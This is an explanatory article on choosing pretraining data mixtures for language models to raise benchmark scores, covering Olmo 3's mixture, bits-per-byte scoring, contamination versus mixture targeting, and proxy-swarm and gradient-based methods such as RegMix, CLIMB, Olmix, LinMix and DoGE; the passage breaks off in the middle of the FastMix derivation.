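# Optimising pretraining data mixtures for benchmark tasks: general capability or benchmark-specific gains?

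## What is a data mixture, and what does it mean to aim one at a benchmark?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Current runs use trillions of tokens, which developers choose from sources such as web pages, computer code, scientific papers and mathematics. The data mixture is the set of shares given to each source. A larger share for one source leaves a smaller share for the rest.

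Developers used to set these shares by judgement. Increasingly, they use computation to search for the mixture that gives the best scores on a fixed list of benchmarks, which are sets of questions or problems with a rule for marking the answers. If the procedure works, it will raise those scores, but it is harder to say whether the model also gets better at tasks outside the list. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises.

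### A real mixture

Many developers don't publish their data mixtures, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into the 5.93 trillion tokens assembled for pretraining two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Domain | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
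| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A domain is any group of documents that the developer treats as one unit when setting shares. The domains in the table are sources, but the same team also sorted its web pages into 24 topics and its code by programming language, and set a share for each topic and language.

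The third column gives the natural distribution, the mixture in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. The final mixture deliberately gives code almost five times its natural share and mathematical web pages seven times theirs. Neither pool is large enough to fill its share without repetition, so training goes through the code about three times and the mathematical pages four or five times, while close to half of the available web text goes unused. Because a model learns less from text with each repetition, the team avoided repeating any domain more than roughly four to seven times.

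### The problem stated formally

Suppose there are $m$ domains. A mixture is a vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_m)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the set of all such vectors is the probability simplex $\Delta$. (With three domains it is a triangle, and each corner is a diet of one domain only.) A training run of $R$ tokens takes $p_i R$ of them from domain $i$ and produces a model with $S$ parameters, written $\mathrm{LM}(S, R, p)$. Let $f_j$ be that model's error on target task $j$, one of the $n$ benchmarks the developer cares about. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, the account of the mixing method behind Olmo 3, write the aim as

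$$\min_{p \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\big(\mathrm{LM}(S, R, p)\big).$$

Before the optimisation starts, someone has already drawn the boundaries between domains and chosen the tasks. Using a plain average also matters because it counts every task equally. In the Olmix experiments, each subject of a large exam and each programming language of a coding test is a separate task.

The term $\mathrm{LM}(S, R, p)$ is hard to evaluate because it stands for an entire pretraining run. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as bilevel, meaning that every step of an outer search over mixtures contains a complete training problem. No formula links $p$ to the finished model's score, so the only sure way to learn how well a mixture works is to train on it. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about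 47 days, mostly on 1,024 processors. If the shares of six domains vary in steps of ten percentage points, there are 3,003 possible mixtures, and testing them one after another at that rate would take nearly four centuries. With 24 topics, there are more than 92 million mixtures. Practical methods therefore train small proxy models on a sample of mixtures and use the results to predict how the rest would perform.

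### How to score a base model

A base model has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so it simply continues text. One way to test it on a multiple-choice question, the "cloze" method, is to compute the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable answer as its choice. Another is to list all the options with letters and see which letter the model picks. For mathematics and code, the model usually writes out an answer and a program checks it. All of these methods give an accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right.

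Accuracy is a poor guide when the model is small. On four-option questions a weak model scores around 25% whatever it has read, and on word problems it scores close to zero. Developers of mixtures mostly use another measure, bits per byte (BPB):

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

A lower bits-per-byte (BPB) score is better. For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is "Paris", which is five bytes long. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1 in 32 needs 5 bits to encode it, so it scores 1.0. If a better mixture raises the probability to 1 in 4, the model needs only 2 bits and scores 0.4. BPB improves even if the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability, which would leave its accuracy unchanged.

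Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much it helps to use BPB instead of accuracy. They trained models on 25 different pretraining datasets and checked how often 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the rankings by accuracy agreed for 46% of pairs, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the rankings by BPB agreed for 76.7%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, agreement rose from 68.3% with accuracy to 95.3% with BPB. For the average score over all 30 benchmarks, the gain was smaller, from 77.0% to 83.7%. BPB helps mostly because it is less affected by noise. On MBPP, the spread between 1-billion-parameter models was only twice the variation within a single training run when measured by accuracy, but about 42 times when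 measured by BPB.

These figures compare BPB in a small model with BPB in a larger one. They don't show how many more questions the larger model will get right. BPB also depends on the exact wording of one answer, which for mathematics and code is a solution somebody wrote out in full. A model that would solve the problem correctly in another style gets a worse BPB.

### Three practices that are easy to confuse

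Aiming a mixture at a benchmark can sound like cheating, partly because it resembles contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Contamination often happens by accident, because crawlers collect web pages where benchmarks have been posted. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes the harm as a problem of interpretation, because a higher score may come from a stronger ability or from a memorised answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

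Training on a benchmark's training set is different from training on its test items. Many benchmarks come with practice examples that are separate from the test items but similar in style. A model trained on them hasn't seen the test answers, but it has seen many questions of the same kind. *Task Contamination* (2023) gives this practice its name and objects that it undermines any claim to test a model on an unfamiliar task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests that after a model has seen three GSM8K-style problems, solving a fourth may still require reasoning, but after 10,000, the model can solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

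Developers also create such material. For a short stage after the main pretraining, the Olmo 3 team took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and generated 100 similar problems from each, with worked solutions. A brief trial on equal parts of this material and web text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points from its level before the trial. Its GSM8K score rose by 13.9, so the gain was not confined to the benchmark that the data imitated. The team kept question-and-answer data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because it changes benchmark scores so much that it can hide the effect of everything else.

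Mixture optimisation means choosing ordinary documents because they raise a benchmark score. The developer changes only how much code, web text or science the model trains on, and uses the benchmark to measure the effect. The training data need not include test items or practice questions. *Llemma* (2023), which presents a language model for mathematics, gives a simple example. Its developers briefly trained 7-billion-parameter models on three ratios of scientific papers, web pages and code, and kept the ratio (2:4:1) that made the text of the MATH training set most predictable. The margin was small, with a perplexity (lower means more predictable text) of 1.478 against 1.482 and 1.487 for the other two.

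In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) group both legitimate practices together as the use of knowledge about the tests at training time. They include Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers chose the data mixture using trial runs scored on benchmarks. They consider this use of test knowledge acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

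Aiming a mixture at a benchmark can overlap with contamination, though. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, takes many of its items from the how-to site WikiHow. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, points out that most web crawls probably include WikiHow pages and that curation determines how often they appear in training. A mixture that favours how-to pages because they help on HellaSwag may teach the model common sense, expose it more often to the test's sources, or quite possibly both.

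### From hand-set weights to open targeting

Developers based early mixtures on their opinions of dataset quality. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's developers trained GPT-3 by sampling more often from the datasets they considered higher in quality. Over 300 billion tokens, training made up to 3.4 passes through some of these datasets and less than one through the large web crawl. The Pile, a public dataset of the same period, gave Wikipedia 9% on similar grounds. Wikipedia's share in Olmo 3 is only 0.04%, but training runs have grown enormously since then while Wikipedia has stayed roughly the same size. Google's developers began to use measurements in *GLaM* (2021), setting the weights by how well each component did in a smaller model, with a check against over-sampling small sources.

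Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, objected to tuning on tasks. It could take thousands of training runs, they argued, and it risked overfitting to whichever tasks the developers had picked. Their alternative aims at loss, the model's error in predicting text, across all domains, and at no benchmark. It starts with a small reference model trained on default weights. A second model of the same size then trains while the weights $\alpha$ shift, step by step, toward the domains where it lags furthest behind the reference:

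$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\alpha \in \Delta} \sum_i \alpha_i \left[ \text{loss}_i(\theta) - \text{loss}_i(\text{reference}) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the second model's parameters. The average of $\alpha$ over the run becomes the mixture for the large model. When 280-million-parameter models were used to set the mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of The Pile's general web text rose from 11% to 61%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests rose by 6.5 points. On GLaM's dataset, the mixture from a second round of the procedure performed as well as weights that Google had tuned on tasks, including tasks in the evaluation. That is a respectable result for a method that uses no information about the tests, but five tests are few, and GLaM's eight domains leave less room for the mixture to matter. The mixture was also somewhat unstable, since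 a 1-billion-parameter proxy put most of the extra weight on a different collection of web pages.

More recent methods tend to target specific benchmarks explicitly. Olmo 3's mixture minimises predicted average BPB over a suite of benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that spreads weight over more than 50 groups of datasets and predicts benchmark results separately for each group of capabilities. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) derives different mixtures for balanced and specialised sets of target benchmarks. *FastMix* (2026), however, still optimises for low loss on a sample of web text and uses its 14 benchmarks only to evaluate the result. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, reports that an automatic method did not improve on weights set by hand after training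 a model on each large source.

### Does every method have a target?

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, argues that older methods of selecting data also targeted benchmarks, though less openly. "Quality" only has meaning relative to a use, since nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news report without knowing what the reader needs. Developers do have a use in mind, because they build a filter or a mixture, train a model, check its benchmark scores and revise. For example, the makers of DCLM, a widely used web dataset, trained their quality filter to recognise text resembling certain Reddit explanations and chatbot instructions. They chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks, so benchmark results shaped the filter even though it contains no benchmark.

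The argument is sound, and it also applies to DoReMi, whose paper uses benchmark scores to show that the method worked. But it establishes that a target exists and does little to show how strongly the method optimises for it. A team that tries a dozen recipes and keeps the best uses the benchmarks to make one choice among twelve, while a team that computes shares for 24 topics from the scores on 52 tasks, as in the Olmix experiments, uses them to set every share. If optimising for a measure can make it less reliable, the risk is greater for the second team.

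### How far away is the held-out benchmark?

The natural check is a held-out benchmark, one that played no part in choosing the data. The phrase covers very different distances.

New items from the same benchmark are the closest to those that guided the data selection. Apple's method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects web documents that resemble a benchmark's training examples, then scores the model on that benchmark's test items. Success on the test items is unlikely to come from memorised answers, but it cannot show much more than that, because they share their format, subject matter and style with the training examples.

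A different test of the same ability is more demanding. The Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks for this kind of test, including DeepMind Math for mathematics and LBPP for programming, each matched to a broad capability that the mixture was meant to improve. If a mixture raises GSM8K scores but leaves scores on other mathematics tests unchanged, the gain is benchmark-specific.

The most distant kind of test measures a different ability, such as answering common-sense questions when the developer chose the model's data to improve its coding. If the model scores lower on those questions but has really improved at programming, it has specialised, which may be exactly what the developer wanted. A higher score on them would be evidence of a more general improvement.

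Published splits often don't make these distances clear. In one of its settings, BETR targets 39 benchmarks and tests on 10 others, but the two sets may still test some of the same abilities. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports the best average accuracy on benchmarks that its optimisation never used, but this result is less informative the more closely those benchmarks resemble the ones it did use.

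## How does a swarm of small models find the mixture that scores best?

Most methods that use proxy models search for a mixture in much the same way. The developer trains a swarm of small proxies, each on a different mixture, and scores each one on every target task. The developer then fits a formula, called the surrogate, to those scores to predict how any other mixture would score, and trains the large model on the mixture predicted to score best.

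### Training the swarm

In the Olmix study, Chen and colleagues sorted a web dataset into 24 topics and trained 128 proxies, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens apiece. They measured the BPB of each proxy on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. The result was a table with one row per proxy, each holding 24 topic shares and 52 scores. If compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, the whole swarm used about 12% as much compute as a single run at the next scale up, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

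The mixtures usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random sets of shares that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ for each domain $j$, and the average share of domain $j$ is $\alpha_j$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. When that sum is large, draws lie close to the average, and when it is small, most draws give nearly everything to a few domains. Developers tend to set the average to the natural distribution, so that a domain with little text rarely gets a large share.

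Chen and colleagues found that the choice of centre mattered little unless the centre was poor. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture had an average BPB of 0.765 when the swarm was centred on the natural distribution, 0.763 when it was centred on a mixture favoured by an earlier search, and 0.797 when the centre was deliberately bad. They also compared sparse swarms, in which many proxies see no text from some domains, with dense swarms, in which every proxy sees every domain. Sparse swarms worked better for web topics and dense ones for curated sources. They guess that this is because the best mixture leaves out some web topics entirely, such as adult content, whereas people only curate sources that have some use.

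### The log-linear surrogate

Let $i$ number the tasks and $j$ the domains. For each task, Olmix fits the formula

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p), \qquad A_i \cdot p = \sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij}\, p_j .$$

The hat marks a prediction, here the BPB on task $i$ of a proxy trained on mixture $p$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the BPB that no choice of mixture can remove. The vector $A_i$ holds one coefficient for each of the $m$ domains, and moving a little weight from one domain to another with a lower coefficient lowers the predicted BPB. Fitting means choosing $c_i$ and the $A_{ij}$ so that the predictions match the swarm's observed scores as closely as possible. Each task has $m + 1$ unknowns, so fitting them takes at least $m + 1$ proxies.

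The exponential comes from *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five blends of two domains, GitHub code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, its logarithm fell linearly as that domain's share rose. They then tried four candidate formulas on mixtures of three domains and kept one that predicted well with few coefficients. They rejected the power laws common elsewhere because under a power law the loss goes to infinity as a share approaches zero, while a model trained on no code still predicts code tolerably well. Their formula also had a multiplier in front of the exponential, which Chen and colleagues dropped because the shares sum to 1, so adding the same constant to every $A_{ij}$ has the same effect.

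For a single task, the mixture that minimises the log-linear surrogate always consists of one domain. This is because the exponential rises with $A_i \cdot p$, a weighted average of the coefficients, which is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest coefficient. The best mixture can be balanced only if the tasks need different data or the developer imposes limits on the mixture.

### An example with two domains

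Suppose the only domains are code and web text, and let $x$ be the share of code. There are two target tasks, one in programming and one in common sense, and an invented swarm has produced these surrogates:

$$\text{code task: } c + \exp(-0.2 - 2.0x), \qquad \text{common-sense task: } c' + \exp(-1.5 + 1.2x).$$

More code improves the first score and worsens the second. The constants $c$ and $c'$ don't affect the choice of mixture, so the table shows only the part of the BPB that depends on $x$.

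| Code share | Code task | Common-sense task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 57% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

With equal weights, the average is lowest where a little more code would help one task exactly as much as it hurts the other:

$$2.0\,\exp(-0.2 - 2.0x) = 1.2\,\exp(-1.5 + 1.2x).$$

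Taking logarithms gives $x = (1.3 + \ln(2.0/1.2))/3.2 \approx 0.57$. The best mixture is therefore about 57% code, though unequal weights would change that share. Going from 5% to 57% code nearly doubles the part of the common-sense score that depends on the mixture. A higher score is worse here, and the average doesn't show this decline.

### The penalty and the repetition cap

Olmix adds two restraints to the average. Its full objective is

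$$\min_{p \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R} \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The first term is the average predicted BPB over the $n$ tasks, and $\Delta$ is again the set of all mixtures. In the second term, $p_0$ is the natural distribution and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j / p_{0,j})$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p$ equals $p_0$ and grows as the two move apart. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the natural distribution. Chen and colleagues use 0.05 because they found that a modest penalty produced better large models than none. In the repetition cap, $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, $R$ is the length of the full training run in tokens, and $k$ is the maximum number of times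 any domain's data may appear in that run.

The cap is necessary because the proxies train on too few tokens to run out of text, so the surrogate would score repeated text as if it were new. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens can take 40% of them from code without repeating any. In a full run where unique code amounts to only 5% of the tokens, the same share requires eight passes over all of it.

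In the two-domain example, if unique code equals 5% of the token budget and $k = 4$, the cap allows at most $4 \times 5\% = 20\%$ code. The average is still falling at 20%, so that is the best permitted share, and it gives slightly more than half of the improvement predicted between 5% and 57%. The penalty is milder. With a natural code share of 5% and $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty alone would lower the best share from 57% to about 42%.

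The cap has a similar effect on real mixtures. When Chen and colleagues relaxed $k$ from 2 to no limit, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell. They suggest that literature had mostly been filling space that more useful topics could not take under the cap. A domain's large share in a published mixture is therefore weak evidence that it helps with the target tasks, because the developer may have run short of better data.

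### RegMix, Data Mixing Laws and CLIMB

Earlier methods differ in nearly every part of this procedure. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 proxies on mixtures of 17 domains from The Pile, using 1 billion tokens for each. The paper gives the size of each proxy as 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues looked at the public code and put it closer to 15 million. The surrogate is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree sorts mixtures by thresholds, such as whether web text exceeds 30%, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture irregular relationships that a simple formula would not fit, but their predictions change in steps, so there is no smooth slope to follow down to a minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore used the surrogate to score a large pool of random mixtures, which it can do at a rate of a million in under ten seconds,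 and averaged the best 100.

RegMix's target was the loss on Pile-CC, the part of The Pile that comes from a general web crawl. Liu and colleagues chose it after training 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures. They found that loss on Pile-CC tracked most benchmark scores better than loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia, so benchmarks still influenced the search indirectly.

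The method assumes that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also beat it in large ones, which its developers call rank invariance. In their test, the surrogate's ranking of the 64 larger models, each trained on 25 billion tokens, had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking by loss on Pile-CC. The correlation for a plain linear surrogate was 0.88. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the final mixture averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, mostly common sense and reading, compared with 45.1% for The Pile's hand-set weights. But training on Pile-CC alone gave 46.8%, so anyone who guessed that general web text helps on these benchmarks could have got most of the gain without a swarm.

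Ye and colleagues reject rank invariance, citing evidence that the order of mixtures changes with model size and training length. They therefore extrapolate each mixture's results to a larger scale before comparing mixtures. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on each of 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens. For each mixture, they extended the usual curves of loss against training steps and model size to estimate the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model after 100 billion tokens, then fitted the exponential formula to these estimates. Training on the default mixture of the RedPajama dataset would have needed 48% more steps to match the loss on The Pile of the model trained on their chosen mixture. However, by the parameters-times-tokens rule, the pilot runs used more than five times the compute of the run they improved, while Liu and colleagues put their swarm's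 compute at 2% of one large run's. Extrapolation on this scale makes sense only for a much larger final model.

Both methods begin with labelled sources, but *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, creates its own domains. It uses a small model to turn each web document into a vector, so that documents with similar meanings lie close together, and groups the vectors into 1,000 clusters. It then discards the clusters that automatic quality ratings mark as poor, which leaves 240, and merges neighbouring clusters until about 20 remain.

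CLIMB also spreads its search over rounds, because a swarm drawn all at once uses most of its runs on mediocre mixtures, where nobody needs accurate predictions. Diao and colleagues first trained 64 proxies, fitted boosted trees to the results, and drew the next 32 mixtures from those with the best predicted scores. They then refitted the trees to all 96 results and drew a final 16 the same way. The targets were three benchmarks: PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), ARC-Easy (school science) and HellaSwag. The models had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the search was for the mixture to use for a further 40 billion. At 1 billion parameters, CLIMB averaged 60.4% on six benchmarks that include the three targets, compared with 59.4% for RegMix and 57.9% for a random mixture.

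It is less clear how much the rounds contributed. Dividing the same 112 runs into two or four rounds lowered the average only to about 60.1%, which could easily be noise. Doubling the number of runs raised the average to 61.1%. The final mixture gave most of its weight to four clusters and almost nothing to most of the others. Diao and colleagues found that training from scratch needed a more even spread, which is plausible, since a model already trained on 10 trillion tokens needs less variety in the last 40 billion.

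| Method | Domains | Swarm | Surrogate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix, by Liu and colleagues | 17 sources | 512 proxies | Boosted trees | Loss on web text |
| Data Mixing Laws, by Ye and colleagues | 7 sources | 20 mixtures at 4 sizes | Exponential formula | Loss on The Pile |
| CLIMB, by Diao and colleagues | About 20 clusters | 112 proxies in 3 rounds | Boosted trees | 3 benchmarks |
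| Olmix, by Chen and colleagues | 24 topics | 128 proxies | One exponential formula per task | 52 tasks |

### How many proxies, and which surrogate?

Each of these teams reported that its own surrogate fitted well, which gave other developers little basis for choosing among them. The Olmix study varied one choice at a time, using the 24 web topics and 52 tasks. It judged most choices by the average BPB of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

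Chen and colleagues tried swarms of between one and five times $m + 1$ proxies, where $m$ is the number of domains, with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. They measured error as the distance from the best mixture found in the same set of trials. The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on the number of domains. It was close to zero from three times upward, so extra runs had stopped helping, though a better mixture could still exist. They advise training at least $3(m+1)$ proxies, or 75 for 24 topics. By that rule, RegMix's 17 domains would need 54 proxies instead of 512, provided the surrogate is log-linear. Some earlier work had assumed that the number of proxies must grow with the square of the number of domains, though Ye and colleagues had already seen that it need not.

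Swarm size also explains much of the disagreement about which surrogate works best. With 25 proxies, a sum of power laws, one for each domain, predicted most accurately. From 75 proxies onward, the log-linear formula was the most accurate, and boosted trees were still less accurate than it at 118. A team with 512 proxies and a team with 20 could therefore prefer different surrogates and both be right for their own swarm. Chen and colleagues add that RegMix's code used the same mixtures to decide when to stop adding trees and to measure accuracy, which would somewhat inflate the trees' reported accuracy.

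Fitting a separate surrogate to each of the 52 tasks gave an average BPB of 0.765. A single surrogate for the average of all the tasks gave 0.774, and one for each of the three families (mathematics, code and question answering) gave 0.777. The algebra may explain why 52 surrogates did better than one. Whatever a single log-linear surrogate is fitted to, its optimum puts all the weight on one domain, and only the penalty and the cap prevent that mixture from being chosen. Using 52 surrogates makes it possible to represent that code helps some tasks and hurts others.

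The study also tested whether to apply the repetition cap to the swarm, to the final optimisation, or to both. Capping only the swarm, by discarding proxy mixtures that broke the cap, did not teach the surrogate which mixtures were feasible, and the optimised mixture repeated one domain five times when the limit was four. Applying the cap only in the final optimisation kept the mixture within the limit and gave the best BPB, 0.765. Applying it at both stages gave 0.786, the worst of the three, probably because the restricted swarm covered too little of the space of mixtures.

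Even at three runs per domain, the runs add up when a developer keeps changing the data. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of additions, removals and revisions that took the number of domains from 24 to 64. Repeating the full search after every change took 832 proxies and improved average BPB by 12.2% over the natural distribution. They also tried freezing the relative shares of the unchanged domains and treating them all as one domain in the next search. This took 216 proxies and improved average BPB by 11.6%.

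### Where should the proxies sit?

Two papers from 2026 argue that developers have worried too much about the surrogate and too little about which mixtures the proxies train on. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians solved a version of this problem decades ago, for products whose quality depends on the proportions of their ingredients. The classical tool is the Scheffé model, which gives each ingredient a coefficient and adds a term for each pair:

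$$\hat f(p) = \sum_{j} \beta_j\, p_j + \sum_{j < l} \beta_{jl}\, p_j\, p_l .$$

A negative $\beta_{jl}$ means that domains $j$ and $l$ give a lower loss together than their separate coefficients would predict. Mao and Du fitted this model to RegMix's published results, using a method that drops weak terms. The fitted model ranked the 64 larger models about as well as boosted trees did, with correlations of 0.975 and 0.962 respectively and overlapping margins of error. Of the 63 pairs the method kept, 51 had negative coefficients, and the four strongest were for web text paired with arXiv papers, biomedical articles, legal opinions and code.

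Mao and Du interpret this as complementarity, meaning that scientific papers are poor data alone but valuable alongside web text. Diminishing returns from web text also fit most of the same numbers. RegMix's target was loss on web text, and the first few per cent of web text presumably help far more than the last few. When shares must sum to 1, these diminishing returns appear in the Scheffé model as a negative coefficient between web text and every other domain. The log-linear surrogate produces the same pattern without any pair terms. Only the 12 positive coefficients, which mark pairs that do worse together than expected, need a further explanation.

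They also computed which set of proxy mixtures would make the Scheffé model's predictions most precise on average. Most of the shares in this design are 0, one half or 1, so the typical proxy trains on a single domain or an equal blend of two. In simulation, the design ranked the larger models as well as RegMix's original 512 proxies did, with about a quarter fewer proxies. But they trained no new models, and the simulated scores came from the Scheffé model itself, which considerably favours a design made for that model. A proxy trained only on court opinions may also behave in ways that no quadratic formula predicts.

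*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) tested a related idea by training models. The method builds each proxy mixture by taking the domains in random order and filling each one to its repetition cap until the shares reach 100%. Every domain is then either at its cap or absent, except for one that takes whatever is left. The next proxy uses the same order in reverse, so that the domains missing from one run appear in the other. With the swarm spread out like this, a linear surrogate is enough. Ranking the domains by coefficient and filling them to their caps from the top then gives the best mixture without any search.

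The advantage was much larger with more domains. With 24 web topics and 512 proxies, every surrogate fitted well under either kind of sampling. When ARC (school science questions) was the target, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens scored 51.0% with LinMix, 49.6% with RegMix and 48.6% with Olmix. When Baniecki and colleagues divided the same web text into 288 domains by topic and format, LinMix scored 51.1%, while RegMix fell to 44.9% and Olmix to 43.5%, no better than the natural distribution. The Dirichlet swarm had 1,024 proxies, more than the 867 that Olmix's rule would require, yet no surrogate ranked unseen mixtures with a correlation above 0.39. The rule of $3(m+1)$, which its developers checked on up to 24 domains, evidently works only when the swarm is varied enough.

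The lack of variety was partly due to the set-up, because Baniecki and colleagues rejected every Dirichlet draw that broke the cap. With hundreds of small domains, almost any lopsided draw breaks it, so the accepted mixtures all lay near the natural distribution and the proxies' scores barely differed. They therefore applied the cap to the swarm as well as to the final optimisation, the arrangement that came last in the Olmix study. The comparison is convincing evidence that a developer learns very little from a swarm clustered around one mixture, but it didn't test Olmix on 288 domains with the unrestricted swarm that its developers recommend.

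LinMix also did well at a larger scale, on 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens from 40 domains, with a separate mixture for each target. The model trained on the mixture aimed at MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, solved 44.4% of them, against about 30% for each of RegMix, Olmix and the natural distribution. It also scored 28.0% on HumanEval, a different programming test not used in the search, where the next best method scored 24.4%. In contrast, the mixture aimed at HellaSwag beat Olmix by 2.9 points on HellaSwag but did not beat it on PIQA, another common-sense test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

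A linear surrogate has no diminishing returns, so it favours filling the highest-value domains to their caps. With 24 topics and HellaSwag as the target, the best mixture consisted of four topics at their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Chen and colleagues had given adult content as an example of text to leave out. Baniecki and colleagues got better results from a variant in which each additional document from a domain counts slightly less than the one before. This added social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industrial pages to the mixture.

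## What other ways are there to reweight domains toward chosen tasks?

A developer using a swarm learns only each proxy's final score. Training also produces other information, such as the direction in which each domain's text pushes the model's parameters. Several methods use this information to choose a mixture after training a single proxy, or one model per domain. They can use far less compute than a swarm, but they rely on approximations that hold best over short stretches of training.

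### Gradient alignment

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one step of size $\eta$ on a mixture with shares $p_j$, its loss on some target text changes by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_j p_j W_j, \qquad W_j = \nabla \ell_j(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{target}}(\theta).$$

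$\nabla \ell_j$ is the gradient of the loss on domain $j$. The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. $W_j$ is positive if a step that lowers the loss on domain $j$ also lowers the target loss, and negative if the step raises the target loss.

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, turned this into a method. They train one proxy with 82 million parameters for 10,000 steps, and at each step they update the shares by

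$$p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j \exp(\eta W_j/\mu)}{\sum_l p_l \exp(\eta W_l/\mu)}.$$

As in DoReMi, the mixture for the large model is the average of the shares over the run. The constant $\mu$ controls how fast the shares move. Without it, the best choice at each step would put all the weight on the domain with the largest $W_j$, much as a single log-linear surrogate always picks one domain.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the target's gradient is $(3, 1)$. If the gradients for code, web text and poetry are $(2, 0)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, their inner products with the target gradient are 6, 2 and −1. If the three domains start with equal shares and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one update changes the shares to 46% code, 31% web text and 23% poetry.

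To aim the method at a particular task, a developer can use a collection of text from outside the training domains as the target. For their main result, however, Fan and colleagues used all the training domains together as the target. $W_j$ then includes the squared length of domain $j$'s own gradient, so a domain also gains weight if the model has not yet learned it well. On SlimPajama, a dataset with seven sources, a 684-million-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 1.7 points more than one trained on equal shares across six tests of reasoning, science and word meaning, none of which were used to choose the mixture. None of the tests involves programming, so they could not reveal any harm from the method's low share of GitHub code.

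The inner product describes only the next training step, so a domain that helps only after many steps may get too little weight. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of data mixing that methods like DoGE also rely on rank invariance between small and large models, as RegMix does.

### FastMix

*FastMix* arrives at nearly the same inner product by a different route. Its developers start from the fact that drawing domain $j$ with probability $p_j$ has the same average effect, up to a constant factor, as drawing every domain equally often and multiplying the loss on domain $j$ by $p_j$. The shares then appear in the training loss as ordinary numbers, and gradient descent can adjust them alongside the model's parameters. After one step, the slope of the target loss with respect to a share is

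$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{target}}}{\partial p_j} = -\eta \, \nabla \ell_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1}) \cdot \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t).$$

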